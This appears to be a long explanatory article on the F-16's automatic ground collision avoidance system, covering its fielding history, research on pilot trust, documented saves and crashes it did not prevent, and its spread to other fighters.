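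Pilots would soon have ignored a spoken warning that sounded on every approach, for the same reasons they ignored earlier warnings. This would have been a drawback of keeping the warning while inhibiting the fly-up, which might have been possible because a warning does not take control from a pilot who is about to land.

The standby rule has a useful side effect when a pilot forgets to lower the gear. Auto GCAS remains active on the approach and should pull the aircraft away from the runway. This is probably why The Aviationist's article predicts an end to accidental wheels-up landings.

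### A recovery on request

The same upgrade gave F-16 pilots the pilot-activated recovery system, a button that starts a recovery at any time. A flight surgeon who rode in the back of an F-16 described two demonstrations in The Aviationist. In the first, the pilot rolled upside down at about 20,000 feet, entered a 30-degree dive and pressed the button. The aircraft rolled 180 degrees to wings level and pulled 5 g, with the load building by 4 g each second. In the second, the nose was 30 to 40 degrees above the horizon, and the autopilot controlled roll and yaw while letting the nose drop until the aircraft was level.

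The button is meant for pilots who know they are disoriented and can still act. The Aviationist distinguishes this from disorientation that pilots do not recognise and disorientation so severe that they cannot respond. Only Auto GCAS can help in those two cases. The pilot who died in December 2014 would have had no reason to press the button, because he did not know anything was wrong.

Other manufacturers have pursued the same idea. According to Code7700, the French Dassault Rafale extends it with an automatic recovery for disoriented pilots.

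The F-16 also has older functions that limit or replace the pilot's commands, and they divide control differently. One is the limiter on angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft can go out of control if this angle grows too large. The pilot keeps flying while the limiter is active. Griffin and colleagues describe a version for the digital F-16 that reduces the pilot's nose-up command at high angles of attack. In their proposed equivalent for older jets, the reduction applies only above 20 degrees and disappears when the pilot pushes the nose down.

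Another of these functions stops a spin when the aircraft has stalled upside down, where a disoriented pilot may press the wrong rudder pedal. The computer disconnects the pedals and applies the correct rudder itself, but only if the aircraft is in this inverted stall and the pilot is pressing the manual override switch. Oddly, pressing the override gives the computer more control. Auto GCAS could not have depended on a switch in this way, because it has to work even when the pilot does not press anything.

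| Means | Who must act, and when | If the pilot is unconscious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pulling up first | The pilot, before the last safe moment | The fly-up begins |
| Adding g with the stick | The pilot, during the fly-up | The fly-up continues at about 5 g |
| Override function | The pilot, during the fly-up | The pilot cannot use it deliberately |
| Switching the system off | The pilot, at any time beforehand | No fly-up |
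| Standby with the gear down | The pilot lowers the gear, and standby follows automatically | No fly-up |
| Pilot-activated recovery | The pilot, while there is height left to recover | No recovery on request, but Auto GCAS still works |
| Recovery from an inverted spin | The pilot holds a switch, and the computer applies rudder | The function does not start |

### From a working system to the squadrons

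The Air Force had a working system in 1998 but did not field it until 2014. Part of the reason was a belief among some decision makers, described by test pilots to Koltai and colleagues, that good pilots don't crash and so didn't need such a system. One version was that "CFIT (controlled flight into terrain) weeds out the weak". Combat systems also tended to get money before safety systems, so supporters began to present Auto GCAS as improving both combat and safety. This evidence comes from people who had worked on the system, wanted it to succeed, and were describing other people's views.

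The belief was poorly supported. Griffin and colleagues report that neither total nor recent flying experience affected the rate of these crashes, and that extra training did not prevent them. Their conclusion may be too strong, since the 1999 Air Force review found an excess of these accidents among crews fairly new to their aircraft. But the review found them among veterans too. The pilot killed in December 2014 had recently qualified as an instructor, and U.S. Air Force investigators recorded that colleagues considered him "one of the best in the squadron".

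Besides attitudes, the cost of new hardware also held the system back, at least in the first years of the delay. The 1998 version needed new avionics and flight control equipment, which Griffin and colleagues call prohibitively expensive at the time. Between 2000 and 2005 the Air Force upgraded much of its F-16 fleet for other reasons, and could then add Auto GCAS without changing the hardware.

The system was demonstrated again in 2000 and 2001 for Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter squadrons, and for a Pentagon test office. In 2001 Major Aaron George, a test pilot at Edwards, and the photographer Judson Brohmer died when their jet flew into the ground. Air Force Reserve Command quotes a later commander of George's squadron, which went on to test Auto GCAS, as saying that a fly-up could have saved them, but their jet did not have the system.

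In May 2003 the Secretary of Defense ordered the armed services to halve their accidents. Niedober and colleagues call this a major turning point. The same year, Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the programme for the Air Force Research Laboratory. Mapes told Shapiro that the accident study he received was unusable because it counted crashes without the flying hours needed to calculate rates. He rechecked the accident reports, obtained the hours and concluded that most deaths in fighters and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or could not react at all, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

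Mapes then wrote the business case that the Pentagon's Defense Safety Oversight Council developed in 2005 and 2006. It found that fighters could meet the accident target only with Auto GCAS. Mapes estimated that each dollar spent on the system would save $65 in replacement aircraft. That figure depends heavily on how many crashes are expected and how many the system prevents, but the financial case would have been strong even if the estimate was far too high. The savings also gave officials a reason to buy the system without having to admit that good pilots crash.

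The council started a new programme in 2006–07 with $2.5 million, and the Air Force Research Laboratory led the flight tests from 2008 to 2010. Shapiro reports 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure. If each fly-up were an independent trial, the failure rate would be below about 0.18 per cent (3 / 1,670) with 95 per cent confidence. The real uncertainty is larger because test crews repeat similar planned dives, and squadron pilots can get into trouble in ways that nobody planned.

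Engineers spent the next years fitting the software into the production F-16. Operational testing ended at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in the summer of 2014, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that fielding would begin that autumn. F-16s with digital flight control computers received the software first. About 400 older US Air Force F-16s had analogue computers with no software to modify, so they had to wait until engineers could fit digital processors into spare slots beside the old circuits.

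## 2012 to 2018: what test pilots and squadron pilots said

While engineers were fitting Auto GCAS to the F-16 fleet, the Air Force paid researchers to find out whether pilots would accept it. Brill and colleagues write that the system met "fierce resistance" from pilots. Pilots who still disliked it once it was in service could switch it off.

Nearly all the public evidence on how far pilots trust Auto GCAS comes from two research projects. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015), an Air Force account, describes both. Nhut Ho, an engineering professor at California State University, Northridge, led the first from 2012 to 2014, before the squadrons had the system. In the second, the Air Force Research Laboratory studied squadron pilots for four years, using questions that Ho had drawn up.

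### Test pilots and engineers before fielding

The first project studied 15 experimental test pilots, who had flown Auto GCAS while it was still in development. Koltai and colleagues report that the pilots were 14 men and one woman, aged 28 to 65, with a median of two and a half years' experience with the system. The pilots were too busy for the two-hour interviews the researchers had planned, so the researchers switched to an online questionnaire followed by a shorter interview. They also watched test missions from briefing to debriefing and joined the pilots at conferences and meals, which helped them learn the pilots' language and win their confidence. Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers and interviewed 12 of them. Most were flight test engineers, and their time on the project ranged from one to 20 years.

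The researchers asked both groups for the highest level of automation they would be comfortable with in Auto GCAS, using Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. Niedober and colleagues report that 80 per cent of the engineers and 65 per cent of the pilots chose level 7, at which the computer acts first and tells the human afterwards. However, 65 per cent does not correspond to a whole number of the 15 pilots. Koltai and colleagues give 64 per cent in one version of their paper, which would fit nine out of 14 if one pilot skipped the question. If two more pilots had chosen level 7, the share would have been 79 per cent, so the gap between pilots and engineers means very little.

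The answers are also less surprising than they look. Auto GCAS already worked at about level 7, so the researchers were in effect asking test pilots whether they accepted a system they had helped to develop. About a third gave some other answer. The pilots with the least experience with the system gave the lowest ratings. Experience may have made the others more comfortable, but pilots who disliked the system may also have spent less time on it.

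The engineers then guessed how pilots would answer. The most common guess was level 7, but only 46 per cent of the engineers chose it. Niedober and colleagues still say the engineers predicted the pilots' preference accurately, and take this as a sign that squadron pilots might accept the system, though they add that pilots who did not know the system might resist it.

Participants also marked their trust on a graph like Lee and See's, which plots trust against capability, once for when they first encountered the system and once for the present. The eleven pilots who completed the graph tended to start with too little trust and, as they gained experience, to move up to just below the diagonal, where trust matches capability. The engineers' average followed the same course. Both groups explained the remaining gap as "healthy skepticism", which the pilots described as part of their training.

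This is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems, because the pilots supplied both numbers. The horizontal axis recorded how capable they thought the system was. Suppose a pilot marks capability at 95 out of 100 and trust at 93. The point falls just under the diagonal and looks like healthy caution, but if the true capability is 85, the pilot over-trusts the system by 8 points. The pilots also marked their initial trust from memory, often after years of seeing the system work, and may have misremembered how sceptical they had been.

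The interviews are more useful on why the pilots trusted the system. Lyons and colleagues found that the main reason was that it avoided false alarms. Pilots also mentioned its reliability in tests, the chevrons that showed when it was about to act, and its familiar recovery maneuver, since they also train to roll level and pull. They became much more accepting once they no longer feared interference. That supports the engineers' decision to rank "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions", at least for pilots who had seen that the system did not interfere.

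Test pilots also knew the people who built the system, a source of confidence that squadron pilots would lack. Most of them strongly agreed that the engineers and managers were competent and that they could talk honestly with them. Koltai and colleagues report that this good opinion raised the pilots' trust in Auto GCAS before they had flown with it. The pilots also said they were more likely to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it than if a manager or an engineer did.

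Squadron pilots would more often depend on hearsay, and some of it was wrong. The researchers heard gossip that Auto GCAS did not work, based on the crash of an aircraft that did not have it. They also met pilots who believed they had flown with Auto GCAS but had flown with a different system. The confusion is understandable because the military had fielded several systems with similar names, but it complicates surveys of opinion about any one of them.

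Many of the test pilots expected age to affect how much pilots trusted automation. They contrasted an older generation that flew "by the seat of your pants" with a younger "Nintendo" generation that had grown up with automation. At meetings of the Society of Experimental Test Pilots, the researchers heard older pilots insist that automation could not replace the pilot. A pilot could hold that view, though, and still want a system that acts for a few seconds. With 15 participants, the study could not show whether older pilots trusted Auto GCAS less. Some participants also suggested that pilots from countries with more conformist cultures would rely on it more, but the study had even less evidence about this because every participant was born in the United States.

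Some pilots valued Auto GCAS for their colleagues, but the two versions of the Koltai paper differ on what they said about their own need for it. In one, a number of pilots said that it would help their colleagues but that they would not need it themselves. In the other, they praised its value to colleagues and did not mention any benefit to their own safety. That is much weaker evidence that they felt no need for it, since a pilot may simply not have thought to mention it. These pilots knew the danger, and nearly all of them mentioned a colleague who had died in a crash into terrain. But pilots who believe that only others need protection will think they lose little by switching the system off.

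### The dispute over the chevrons

The test pilots disagreed about whether squadron pilots should see the chevrons that close on each other before a fly-up. Those in favour said the chevrons made the system predictable and gave pilots a chance to recover by themselves first. Those against feared that pilots would use the chevrons to judge how low they could fly.

Pilots' opinions of the chevrons divided roughly by job. Developmental test pilots, who check that a system works as designed, typically wanted them off by default, while operational test pilots, who judge whether a system suits a squadron's work, typically wanted them on. Koltai and colleagues do not say how many pilots took each side. The difference may be partly because developmental testers worry about whether pilots will use the system outside its intended purpose, while operational testers are closer to the pilot who will be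 startled when the aircraft suddenly rolls and pulls.

Koltai and colleagues suggest that squadrons might not need the chevrons if test pilots had already used them to calibrate their trust during development. This doesn't follow, because a lieutenant who has just joined a squadron lacks the test pilots' experience with the system. If the chevrons help pilots learn when a fly-up will come, newcomers should need them most.

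Both sides could be right about the effects. An accurate display of the remaining margin helps a pilot who wants to recover early as much as one who wants to use up the margin. Showing the chevrons only at the last moment would make them less useful as a guide to flying low, but would also leave pilots less time to react.

Koltai and colleagues outlined an experiment that could settle part of the argument. Some pilots would fly a simulator with the chevrons and others without, and the researchers would check whether either group changed its altitude. No result from such an experiment appears to be public.

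The concern continued after the test programme ended. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots in the first year of the field study and concluded that the cue could change how they flew on operations. They list this among their unanticipated findings, although test pilots had raised the same possibility three years earlier.

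### Would pilots fly lower?

The concern about the chevrons was part of a broader worry that pilots would take more risks because they expected the system to save them. Three of the 15 test pilots said Auto GCAS would change flying. In one version of the paper they meant their own flying, and in the other they meant how pilots in general would fly. Two of the three had long known the system and had been in a position to see other pilots' habits change. One pilot said he had flown lower and more comfortably because he had the system.

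That is the only first-hand account of riskier flying in the study. Three pilots out of 15 are also too few to show how common the attitude was. Even if the 15 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 45 per cent.

Flying lower may not be misuse, since low flying is part of the job and a pilot who does it with less strain may be doing it better. Supporters of Auto GCAS had promoted it as an improvement to combat as well as safety. Flying lower becomes misuse when the pilot is counting on the system to pull up. Koltai and colleagues suspect that fighter culture encourages this, because it rewards pilots for getting an advantage out of whatever they have. The difference is hard to observe because it depends on what the pilot is thinking.

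A rough calculation suggests that if the system prevented 98 per cent of crashes into terrain, the most its designers aimed for, and pilots responded by doubling the risks they took near the ground, crashes would fall to 4 per cent of their former number instead of 2 per cent. Pilots would have to take fifty times the risk to cancel the benefit.

The result is less comfortable if the system is sometimes off or out of order. Suppose that it is unavailable for 5 per cent of flying, and that pilots keep their new habits during that time. Crashes would then come to

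2 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.14

or 14 per cent of their former number, against 7 per cent if pilots had not changed their habits. Over 70 per cent of the crashes would happen while the system was unavailable. The pilot most at risk from over-trust is therefore one who has come to depend on Auto GCAS and does not notice that it has stopped working.

### Squadron pilots after 2014

Test pilots could only predict how squadrons would react. Lachance writes that researchers planned to visit Hill and Shaw Air Force Bases, Eielson in Alaska, Aviano in Italy, Kunsan and Osan in South Korea, and several Air National Guard bases for the field study. They also released a large online survey in April 2015, about seven months after the Air Force began fielding the system and two months after the press reported its first save.

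*Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) analysed replies from 142 F-16 pilots. It found that trust was related to the pilots' characteristics, what they had learned about the system, and the situation in which they used it. This broadly matches earlier research on trust in automation, most of which came from laboratories where mistakes had only minor consequences for the participants.

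Only about 12 per cent of the pilots, roughly 17 people, had experienced an activation. The system had never taken control from the other 125 or so. They could report whether it had stayed out of their way, but they had to rely on briefings, test results and other pilots' stories to judge whether it could save them. The survey is therefore better evidence of Auto GCAS's standing in the squadrons than of how pilots respond when it flies the aircraft.

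Koltai and colleagues cite earlier research on robots in which performance was the best predictor of people's trust, whereas the test pilots had put the absence of false alarms first. These two findings may be the same, because the Auto GCAS researchers later described performance as including both reliability and not getting in the pilot's way. Most of the performance that a pilot who has never needed a fly-up can observe is the system staying out of the way.

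The field researchers also compared novice and experienced F-16 pilots, expecting those with fewer flying hours to trust the system more and become complacent more readily. The novices reported about the same trust as the experienced pilots, but greater potential for complacency. This comparison was based on flying experience rather than exposure to Auto GCAS, so it does not contradict the earlier finding that the test pilots least exposed to the system were the least willing to accept a high level of automation. A pilot who has had Auto GCAS from the start of a career can be new to flying but entirely used to the system.

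Complacency potential is a questionnaire measure of how readily a person would leave a machine unwatched, so the scores do not show that the novices flew less carefully. They do suggest that a survey of trust alone would miss an important difference, since two pilots can trust a system equally while only one keeps checking it.

### Faults, videos and reputations

The interviews help explain how pilots formed opinions of a system that most of them had never seen act. Ho and colleagues asked pilots how their opinions had developed, what they understood about the system, what stories they had heard about it, and what they thought of its displays, ease of use and effect on their flying. They concluded that pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately. The first conclusion is easier to accept than the second, because interviews can show what pilots believe about a system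 but not whether their trust matches what it can actually do.

When Auto GCAS had faults, pilots tended to blame hardware. This would let them keep trusting the software that decides when to recover, even if a particular jet had a bad component. They were probably often right, since the monitors are meant to disable the system when a component fails. But a pilot without a working system is unprotected whatever the cause. And if pilots blamed hardware for every fault, they would be too slow to lose trust in software that had a real flaw.

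Saves raised pilots' trust, and the field study found that videos of saves did too. A head-up display recording of a fly-up shows a pilot much more than a reliability figure does, including how late the recovery starts and how close the ground is. But pilots with little experience of a system may conclude too much from such a recording, because it shows one success and not how often the system is off or unable to act. Members of the research team later recommended showing pilots failures as well as successes. They accepted that this might lower trust, but thought it worthwhile if pilots learned a system's limits.

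Ho and colleagues also found that, by pilots' own account, a fly-up did not harm a pilot's reputation. The researchers had not expected this, perhaps because of the old belief that good pilots don't crash. People who believed that could have taken a fly-up as proof of a bad mistake, which would have given pilots a reason to switch the system off or keep quiet about what it had done. If squadrons treat a fly-up as something that can happen to anyone, pilots can leave the system on without risking embarrassment.

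It is unclear how far this finding holds, because few pilots had yet experienced an activation. Many of those interviewed were probably predicting how their squadron would react, or how they would regard another pilot who had one. Pilots might also be more sympathetic to someone whose fly-up followed G-induced loss of consciousness than to someone who had forgotten to check the altitude.

### From opinions to use

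Only one analysis directly addressed whether pilots used the system. Casey Richardson, who also worked on the survey with Lyons and Ho, tested a standard model of how people come to accept technology. In this model, people who find a technology easy to use are more likely to think it useful, and people who think it useful are more likely to use it. Richardson published the work in a doctoral dissertation, *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* (Richardson, 2017), and later in a journal article.

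Richardson, Truong and Choi (2019), in *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors*, fitted the model with structural equation modelling, which estimates several relationships at once and infers each attitude from a pilot's answers to a group of related questions. Ease of use had a significant but only medium-sized relationship with perceived usefulness, which had a strong relationship with reported use.

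The weak role of ease of use makes sense for Auto GCAS, because the pilot has little to operate. "Use" is harder to interpret, because people choose to start most technology, whereas a pilot uses Auto GCAS by leaving it on. The term therefore covers both pilots who never think about the switch and pilots who decide before every flight to keep the system on. It is also unclear whether pilots use the system because they think it useful, or come to think it useful because they have left it on for months without trouble.

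The article and the survey by Lyons, Ho and colleagues both draw on responses from 142 F-16 pilots surveyed soon after fielding. These are almost certainly the same pilots, so the article does not independently support the survey. Richardson's dissertation also used 142 replies, and all three publications appear to draw on one set of answers.

### How far to rely on the answers

Those answers are all self-reports, and pilots had reasons not to be candid. The Air Force wanted them to use the system, and the people asking the questions worked for or with the Air Force. A pilot who regularly switched Auto GCAS off may not have wanted to say so, even in an online survey. A pilot who relied on it to fly lower had even more reason to keep quiet. Pilots may therefore have underreported both distrust and misuse.

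Participants were also volunteers. This probably skewed the test pilots' answers in the system's favour, and Koltai and colleagues warn of a positive bias from people who had helped develop it. Among squadron pilots the direction of the bias is less clear, because those annoyed by the system had as much reason to answer a survey as those who admired it.

The researchers were also close to the programme. Mark Skoog, who ran much of the flight research on Auto GCAS, co-wrote both papers on the test pilots and the paper on the engineers. Artemio Cacanindin of the Air Force Flight Test Center co-wrote all of these and the field study. Ho sat on the committee for Richardson's dissertation. Such ties were hard to avoid, since outsiders could not have sat in on mission briefings at Edwards. The researchers still published awkward findings, such as the pilot who flew lower, but no independent group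 appears to have repeated the work.

The research may have increased trust as well as measured it. Brill and colleagues list "extensive interviews and surveys of pilot community" among the ways the programme fostered trust. If being consulted made pilots more favourable to the system, the participants would have trusted it more than pilots who were not consulted.

None of these studies could establish what caused pilots to trust Auto GCAS, because the researchers did not assign some pilots to fly with it and others without it, or vary its behaviour to see how trust changed. When pilots who rate the system's performance highly also trust it, good performance may have created the trust. It is equally possible that a generally favourable attitude led them to give high marks on both questions, especially if they had never seen the system act.

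The most useful missing evidence is a record of what pilots did. Flight data showing when they switched Auto GCAS off, for how long and on what kinds of mission could be compared directly with the survey answers. Comparing altitudes flown on similar training routes before and after fielding would test the worry about riskier flying. The Air Force may hold such data, but little or none of it is public. Without it, surveys cannot establish how much of the time the fleet was protected, even if every pilot expressed trust.

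The field study's researchers interviewed some F-22 pilots as well as the F-16 pilots. F-35 Collision Avoidance Technology was among the study's backers, but there appears to be no published study of F-35 pilots' trust in their version of Auto GCAS. More recent research has turned to automation that flies the aircraft for longer. For example, *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) explores how to help pilots divide their attention between an autopilot that manoeuvres the aircraft and the other tasks of air combat.

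## 2014 to 2026: pilots saved, aircraft lost and wider adoption

Most of the F-16 pilots surveyed in 2015 were judging Auto GCAS largely by reputation. That reputation can be compared with the system's record in service, but only part of the record is public. The Air Force and Lockheed Martin publicise saves, and accident boards report on crashes, but almost nothing is public about unnecessary fly-ups.

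### The Arizona save

The best documented save happened on 5 May 2016. Two F-16s from an Arizona Air National Guard squadron that trains foreign pilots were practising the hard turns of a close dogfight. A student from an allied country, known publicly by the call sign Ocho, flew one, and the instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, flew the other. In Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the student says he began to roll and pull while watching the instructor, and the next thing he remembered was waking up. His vision usually narrowed gradually under high g, but that day he had no such warning.

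A recording from the student's head-up display covers the part he could not remember. According to The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016), he pulled as much as 8.4 g, and the uncontrolled descent began at 17,000 feet with the engine in full afterburner. The aircraft's nose fell to 55 degrees below the horizon and its speed passed 600 knots. O'Sullivan called "Two, recover!" three times. At about 8,700 feet and 650 knots, Auto GCAS began the fly-up. Fighter Sweep, a website on fighter aviation, gives a time of 22 seconds, apparently from the loss of consciousness to a point late in the dive. If that is right, the student was unconscious for about twice the average measured in centrifuges.

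A recovery at 8,700 feet may sound early, but a jet diving that fast needs a great deal of height. At 650 knots, or 334 metres a second, a steady 5 g pull out of a 55-degree dive uses about

(334² / 39.2) × (1 − cos 55°) ≈ 1,214 m

or 4,000 feet, before counting the roll and the time the g takes to build. The 8,700 feet was also probably height above sea level, so the ground was closer than the number suggests. Speed made the problem much worse. At 500 knots the same pull would have used about 2,400 feet, but Auto GCAS cannot move the throttle, so the afterburner stayed on.

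The student woke to the word "recover", was confused for about a second, then saw the ground and pulled up. The fly-up had already begun. Without it, the jet would have dropped another 900 feet during that second. O'Sullivan had warned him three times, as a warning system would, but the student could not respond until he was awake.

It is hard to know whether the student would have recovered by himself, but a crash in Nevada two years later shows that a pilot can wake too late to recover. On 4 April 2018 a pilot of the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's display team, flew upside down for about 22 seconds and then pulled into a descending half-loop. Time spent at negative g lowers a pilot's tolerance of the positive g that follows. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the crash, the pilot reached 8.56 g after five seconds and lost consciousness about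 3,500 feet above the ground. He was completely incapacitated for only about five seconds, half the centrifuge average, and began to move the controls again one second before impact.

The investigators calculated that the pilot could not have recovered safely from a dive that steep once he was below 2,300 feet. The jet passed that height roughly two seconds after he stopped flying it, so an automatic recovery would have had to begin almost at once. The investigators do not mention Auto GCAS in their account of the final seconds, and it is unclear whether the jet had a working version. The crash therefore cannot be counted as a failure of the system.

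### Counting saves

The publicly reported number of pilots saved rose quickly at first. Lieutenant Colonel Chris Keithley, who commanded the squadron that had tested Auto GCAS, told Thuloweit in August 2016 that it had saved four pilots "in training and combat". In a later post quoted by Defence Blog, Lockheed Martin claimed 10 pilots and 9 aircraft saved. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin credits it with 13 and 12. Each of these totals includes one more pilot than aircraft, presumably because one of the aircraft was a two-seat F-16 carrying two pilots. The laboratory and the company may have updated their figures at different times.

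The highest of these totals is probably out of date. Lockheed Martin's text refers to June 2019 as a future date, yet the head of the company's Israeli division gave the same figures in December 2026, as "at least" 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Twelve saves in about five years is 2.4 a year, and at that rate there would have been about 14 more in the following six years, with a chance of less than one in a million that there were none. The rate may have changed, but it is much more likely that the company stopped updating the number than that the saves stopped.

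Neither organisation explains alongside its total how it decides what counts as a save. Any test requires an estimate of what would have happened without the fly-up. If the pilot was awake, analysts can calculate whether he or she would have reacted in time, as they did after the AFTI/F-16's near-crash in 1995. If the pilot was unconscious, they have to guess when the pilot would have woken and how well he or she would then have flown. A strict test would count only events in which no plausible reaction could have prevented a crash, while a loose one might count any fly-up for which the pilot was grateful.

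Even so, the saves are probably worth far more than the software cost to add. The Air Force valued the F-16 it lost in December 2014 at $30.8 million, so 12 such aircraft would be worth about $370 million, not counting the pilots.

### Crashes that Auto GCAS did not prevent

The pilot who died in December 2014 was flying an equipped aircraft, but the system was on standby because he had lowered the landing gear. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the crash, he lowered the gear about three minutes before impact, which left him unprotected until the jet hit the ground 9.5 nautical miles from the runway. His wingman, whose gear door had malfunctioned, kept the gear down for the rest of the flight and so presumably had no automatic protection either.

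An active system would very probably have prevented this crash. The jet was descending at about 2,700 feet a minute when it passed 3,000 feet, which is slow compared with a diving attack. Once a 4 g pull has built up, it stops such a descent in about half a second. The pilot pulled 4 g only in the last second of the flight, and starting even a second or two earlier would probably have been enough.

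The pilot had also gone 1,000 feet below the minimum altitude and then joined the approach closer to the runway than written guidance allowed, a shortcut common in the squadron. Staying at the minimum would have given him another 39 seconds to notice the descent, but the investigators could not say whether he would have used them. There is no sign that he flew low because he expected Auto GCAS to protect him.

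Power or navigation failures are another limit, because they can disorient the pilot and disable the protection at the same time. In May 2023 an F-16C in the Pacific lost part of its electrical power, which made its main flight instruments fail. U.S. Air Force investigators found that the main and standby instruments then showed different horizons. The pilot became disoriented, descended too low to recover and ejected at 710 feet. That December another F-16C crashed near Kunsan Air Base in South Korea after its combined satellite and inertial navigation unit failed in bad weather, according to Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*.

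It is unclear whether either jet had Auto GCAS. AFRL describes the F-35 version as relying on satellite positioning and a terrain database, and the F-16's monitors block a fly-up when they detect a fault in the navigation data. If the Kunsan jet had the system, the failure would therefore probably have disabled it. Outages are thus more dangerous than their frequency suggests. The earlier estimate of what would happen if the system were unavailable for 5 per cent of flying treated that time as no riskier than the rest. If that time includes the flights on which the pilot has lost the horizon, it will account for more of the remaining crashes than the estimate assumed.

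Auto GCAS also cannot prevent a crash if the throttle setting makes recovery impossible. A pilot whose engine fails at low altitude usually has to eject, and preventing a collision with another aircraft requires a different system.

No public accident report appears to describe a pilot crashing an F-16 into terrain after switching Auto GCAS off or overriding a correct fly-up. The absence of such reports is fairly informative, because investigators can read the system's state from the crash recorder, as they did in 2014. There also appears to be no report of an aircraft hitting the ground after a fly-up began normally. If the system succeeded in all 12 emergencies in which it acted, its true success rate is probably above 78 per cent (the 95 per cent lower limit, 0.05 to the power 1/12). This is consistent with the designers' claim of 98 per cent, but 12 emergencies are far too few to confirm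 it.

### Fly-ups that were not saves

The 2015 survey gives some indication of how often Auto GCAS activates when it isn't needed. About 17 of the pilots who answered had experienced an activation, but the Air Force had counted only four saved pilots in the whole fleet by August 2016. Even if all four had answered the survey, at least 13 other respondents had experienced activations that the Air Force didn't count as saves.

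These were not necessarily nuisance activations. Some pilots may have triggered the system deliberately to see how it behaved, and others may have been about to pull up when it acted. A few may have been in real danger but recovered too easily for the event to be called a save. The survey does not show how many hours the pilots had flown with the system, so it cannot give a rate per flight hour. It does suggest that most pilots who had felt a fly-up had not been rescued by one, which makes their generally high trust more impressive.

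Thuloweit writes that the test squadron was working on fixes for Auto GCAS problems found after the system was fielded, but does not say what they were. They could have been unwanted fly-ups, failures to act, or something as minor as a faulty status message. There appears to be no public report of a fly-up causing a crash, an injury or a collision with another aircraft. But an unwanted fly-up that ends safely produces no accident report, so little can be inferred from this about how often the system merely annoys pilots.

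O'Sullivan's comments after the Arizona save match what the test pilots had said earlier. Although the instructor had just watched the system save a student, he still judged it partly by whether it would interfere. He called it valuable and said that it worked, but he also mentioned the testing needed to ensure that it was "not going to interfere with what we're trying to do".

### Did the crash rate fall?

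A count of saves is weaker evidence than a fall in crashes, because it depends on judgements about what would otherwise have happened. A better test would compare crashes into terrain per 100,000 flying hours for F-16s with and without Auto GCAS. The Air Force holds these figures, but no such comparison appears to be public. The published evidence for ground warnings in the US Navy's F/A-18 is therefore stronger than the evidence for automatic recovery in the F-16.

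More than 600 newer F-16s, the Block 40 and 50 models, received Auto GCAS starting in 2014, while Lockheed Martin expected the Air National Guard's older Block 30s to get it only in 2020. The Air Force therefore flew similar aircraft with and without the system for about five years, which would allow a good comparison. If Auto GCAS works as well as the saves suggest, crashes into terrain should have fallen sharply in the newer jets and stayed about the same in the older ones.

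Differences between the groups would complicate the result. Guard pilots tend to be more experienced, and the two groups may have flown different missions, such as combat patrols at medium altitude rather than low-level training. The newer jets also received the pilot-activated recovery button in the same upgrade, which might explain part of any improvement. Comparing each group with its own record before 2014 would remove the lasting differences but not the effect of the button.

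The same data would test the save count. If all 12 saves were genuine, the newer jets would have had at least 2.4 crashes into terrain a year without the system, and their earlier record should show a similar rate. That is not implausible, since the accident figures for 1987 to 1996 average about seven a year for fighters and similar types, though from a much larger fleet.

Lockheed Martin reports that the F-35 programme office expects Auto GCAS to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the fleet, which is due to exceed 3,200 aircraft. If each aircraft serves for 30 years, that is about 0.27 collisions prevented per 1,000 aircraft per year. The F-16 had 12 saves among 600 aircraft in five years, or 4 per 1,000 aircraft per year, which is about 15 times the F-35 rate. The difference gives some reason to check the F-16 count, since some of those saves may have been events that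 would not have ended in a crash. The office may also expect F-35 pilots to come close to hitting the ground much less often, or assume that each aircraft will fly fewer hours.

### The F-35, the F-22 and older F-16s

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory handed its work to the programme offices of three fly-by-wire fighters in 2010. The F-16 came first, and in 2016 the Air Force and Lockheed Martin were still only looking at similar systems for the F-22 and F-35. The F-35 version finished flight testing in 2018 and entered service in 2019. Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* describes the same basic sequence as in the F-16, in which the system prompts the pilot, takes over and then returns control. It is less clear what became of the F-22 version.

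The stated reason for extending the system was its record in the F-16. Lieutenant Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who directed F-35 testing, said, "Auto GCAS saves lives, it's been proven in the F-16." AETC's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026), a photo release from the Air Force's training command, mentions a slightly broader purpose, protecting people on the ground as well as pilots and equipment.

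### The US Navy changes course

The US Navy had long relied on warnings in its F/A-18s, with some success. In 2026 it decided to add automatic recovery to the F/A-18E/F Super Hornet and its radar-jamming version, the EA-18G Growler. Aviation Week reports that the purpose is to reduce crashes into terrain. The decision weakens the argument that good warnings are enough, because the Navy had the best evidence for relying on them. It does not refute that argument, since the Navy could think its warnings work well and still want to protect pilots who are unconscious.

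The age of the fleet may also have mattered, though the Navy has not publicly given it as a reason. The Navy has about 550 Super Hornets and is extending their lives from 6,000 to 10,000 flight hours (Trevithick, 2026). Boeing plans to stop building new ones in 2027 and no longer makes the Growler. The Navy will therefore fly these aircraft for many more years and will find it hard to replace any it loses.

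### Israel's contract and the role of pilot acceptance

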